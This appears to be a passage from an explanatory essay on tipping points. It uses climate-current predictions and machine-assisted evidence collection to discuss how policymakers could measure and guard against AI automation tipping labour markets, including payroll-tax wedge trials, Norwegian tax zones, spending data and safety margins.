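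Climate scientists have tried to predict when the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north might collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated from sea temperatures recorded since 1870 and predicted, with 95% confidence, that the currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 with a paper whose title begins *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times*. When they varied the data and the assumptions, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

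One problem is that early measurements came from a few ships, and scientists estimated the missing values. Those estimates change the variance and autocorrelation of the record, so better record-keeping can look like a system losing its resilience. A similar false signal could appear in AI data if a statistics office reworded its survey question about how firms use AI.

### Collecting the evidence by machine

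Another approach is to gather existing findings. Perera and colleagues built a system that searches climate documents for evidence of social tipping. It splits each document into passages, picks out those that seem to describe tipping, rewrites them for clarity and rates them against five published criteria.

The part of the system that picks out passages agreed with the reference labels on 71.4% of a 163-passage test set. Chance agreement would have been about 57%, given how often the system and the reference used each label. On a narrower set of labelled passages, agreement was 87.5%. Another language model, GPT-4.1, labelled the 163 passages, so the 71.4% partly measures how well two models agree.

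Such a tool could save reviewers a lot of reading. But it finds passages where someone claims or describes tipping, and researchers often use the word loosely. People also write more about changes that took off than about those that fizzled out. A large collection could help someone choose cases to study, but counting passages would not show how common tipping points are or where the next one lies.

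### Why AI is a harder case

The spread of AI through the world economy will happen once, so researchers can't compare many cases the way a lake manager can compare lakes or Centola's team could compare ten groups playing the same game. In *Tipping to Climate Action*, Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025) simulate a society in which a committed minority pushes for climate action, with settings chosen so that the majority switches in about half of the runs. Someone who saw only one run, in which nothing changed, could not tell whether the majority was never likely to switch or just happened not to that time.

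Comparing countries is a poor substitute for running repeated trials, because countries adopt the same AI models from the same few suppliers at nearly the same time, and what happens in one affects the others through trade.

Researchers also lack measurements of the feedback loops. In Banerjee and Wang's model, whether a tipping point exists depends on an extra profit margin that nobody has measured. The statistical indicators don't require such measurements, but they work only if conditions change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. Firms take years to reorganise and workers take years to retrain, while AI companies release better models every few months. A two-year window like the one in the car study would span several generations of AI.

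The critical value moves as models improve. Suppose AI can replace 37.5% of a team today, this share rises by two percentage points a year, and a government adopts a permanent wedge of 3% of payroll. In Banerjee and Wang's central case, the wedge is more than enough at first. After about 2.3 years, the share AI can replace passes 42.15% and the same wedge is too small. Taxes on capital have the same weakness if AI raises returns more than growth.

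### What researchers could measure now

Governments could test a wedge in some towns and then withdraw it. New Zealand's experience suggests that withdrawing a wedge can be more informative than introducing it. The table compares what a trial would find in Banerjee and Wang's central case if firms were nearly identical with what it would find if their costs of keeping a team had a standard deviation of 5% of payroll.

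| Share of firms with full teams | Nearly identical firms | Widely varying firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0% | 49% |
| Wedge of 1% of payroll | 0% | 60% |
| Wedge of 2% of payroll | rises towards 100% | 70% |
| Some years after withdrawal | stays near 100% | 49% |

A trial with only one rate could not tell these cases apart. A short trial could also mislead, because even firms that look only at current profit might need about four years of support before the recovery could continue without it. Firms that know a trial will end also have less reason to rebuild their teams than firms that expect lasting support.

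Whole towns would have to take part, because the loop runs through local spending. Researchers could compare them with towns where only a few scattered firms receive the same wedge. If firms vary widely and the wedge is 2%, about 65% of the scattered firms would keep full teams, compared with 70% of firms in towns where every firm receives it. The loop would account for this five-point difference, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,300 firms in each group, and more in practice because firms in the same town resemble each other.

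Studying existing taxes is a cheaper way to measure how automation responds to labour costs. Norwegian employers pay social contributions of 14.1% of wages in the most central areas and nothing in the far north, with several rates in between. Comparing how much work similar firms on either side of a zone boundary give to AI would show whether a difference of a few percentage points matters. Firms near a boundary may still differ in other ways, and some of the tax saving goes into higher wages, so labour costs differ by less than the tax rates do.

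The local spending of displaced workers is probably the easiest of these quantities to measure. Researchers could use bank records to follow people who lose their jobs to AI and see how much less they spend nearby for each dollar of lost earnings. If the figure were 50 cents instead of the 61 that Banerjee and Wang assume, the wedge needed to restart from full automation in their central case would fall from 1.8% of payroll to about 1.2%.

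Hospitals could measure how long skills take to recover. The obvious next study after the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates is to have randomly chosen clinics switch AI off for different lengths of time and record detection rates every month. If the rates recovered within weeks, the loss would matter much less than if recovery took years.

Park and colleagues' model of skill loss also predicts critical slowing down. Near the skilled state, a temporary burst of extra delegation fades at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − K), where K is AI's capability relative to an expert. The burst would halve in about 7 steps at K = 0.8 and in about 28 at K = 0.95. A firm could track how long its staff take to go back to doing their own work after an unusually busy month. If that time grew steadily over successive AI models, it would support the theory before anyone had lost much skill.

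### A wide margin or more evidence

Results from such trials would take years, and a government has to choose a rate in the meantime. Suppose its best estimate of the critical wedge is 3% of payroll, with a standard error of one percentage point. If it sets the wedge at 3%, it has an even chance of failing. At 4% the risk is about 16%, and at 5% it is about 2%.

The right margin depends on how much harm tipping would do compared with the cost of a higher wedge. If tipping would do 20 times as much harm as one extra point on the wedge, the best wedge is about 5%. If it would do ten times as much, the best wedge is still 4.7%. Below about five times, the government does better with no wedge. A more precise estimate of the harm would therefore help most in deciding whether to act, and would change the rate very little once a government has decided to do so.

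A wide margin is less attractive if there is no tipping point. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where automation falls in proportion to the tax, a tax 50% above the ideal rate does as much harm as one 50% below it, and a tax at twice the ideal rate is as bad as no tax.

If adoption starts slowly, there can still be time to reverse a mistake. In the two-contact model, suppose b rises from 5.5 to 5.6 by mistake. The share of adopters takes nearly 70 spells to reach 12.3%, the critical mass at b = 5.5. Until then, returning b to 5.5 undoes the change. If b jumps to 6.5 instead, the town has only about three spells to reverse it.

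The time available to correct a mistake therefore shrinks as the parameter moves further past its critical value. If AI can replace two more percentage points of a team each year and a new law takes four years, a wedge that is just large enough today needs an extra eight points of payroll to remain large enough until the law changes. If a regulator could adjust the rate within 18 months, three extra points would be enough.
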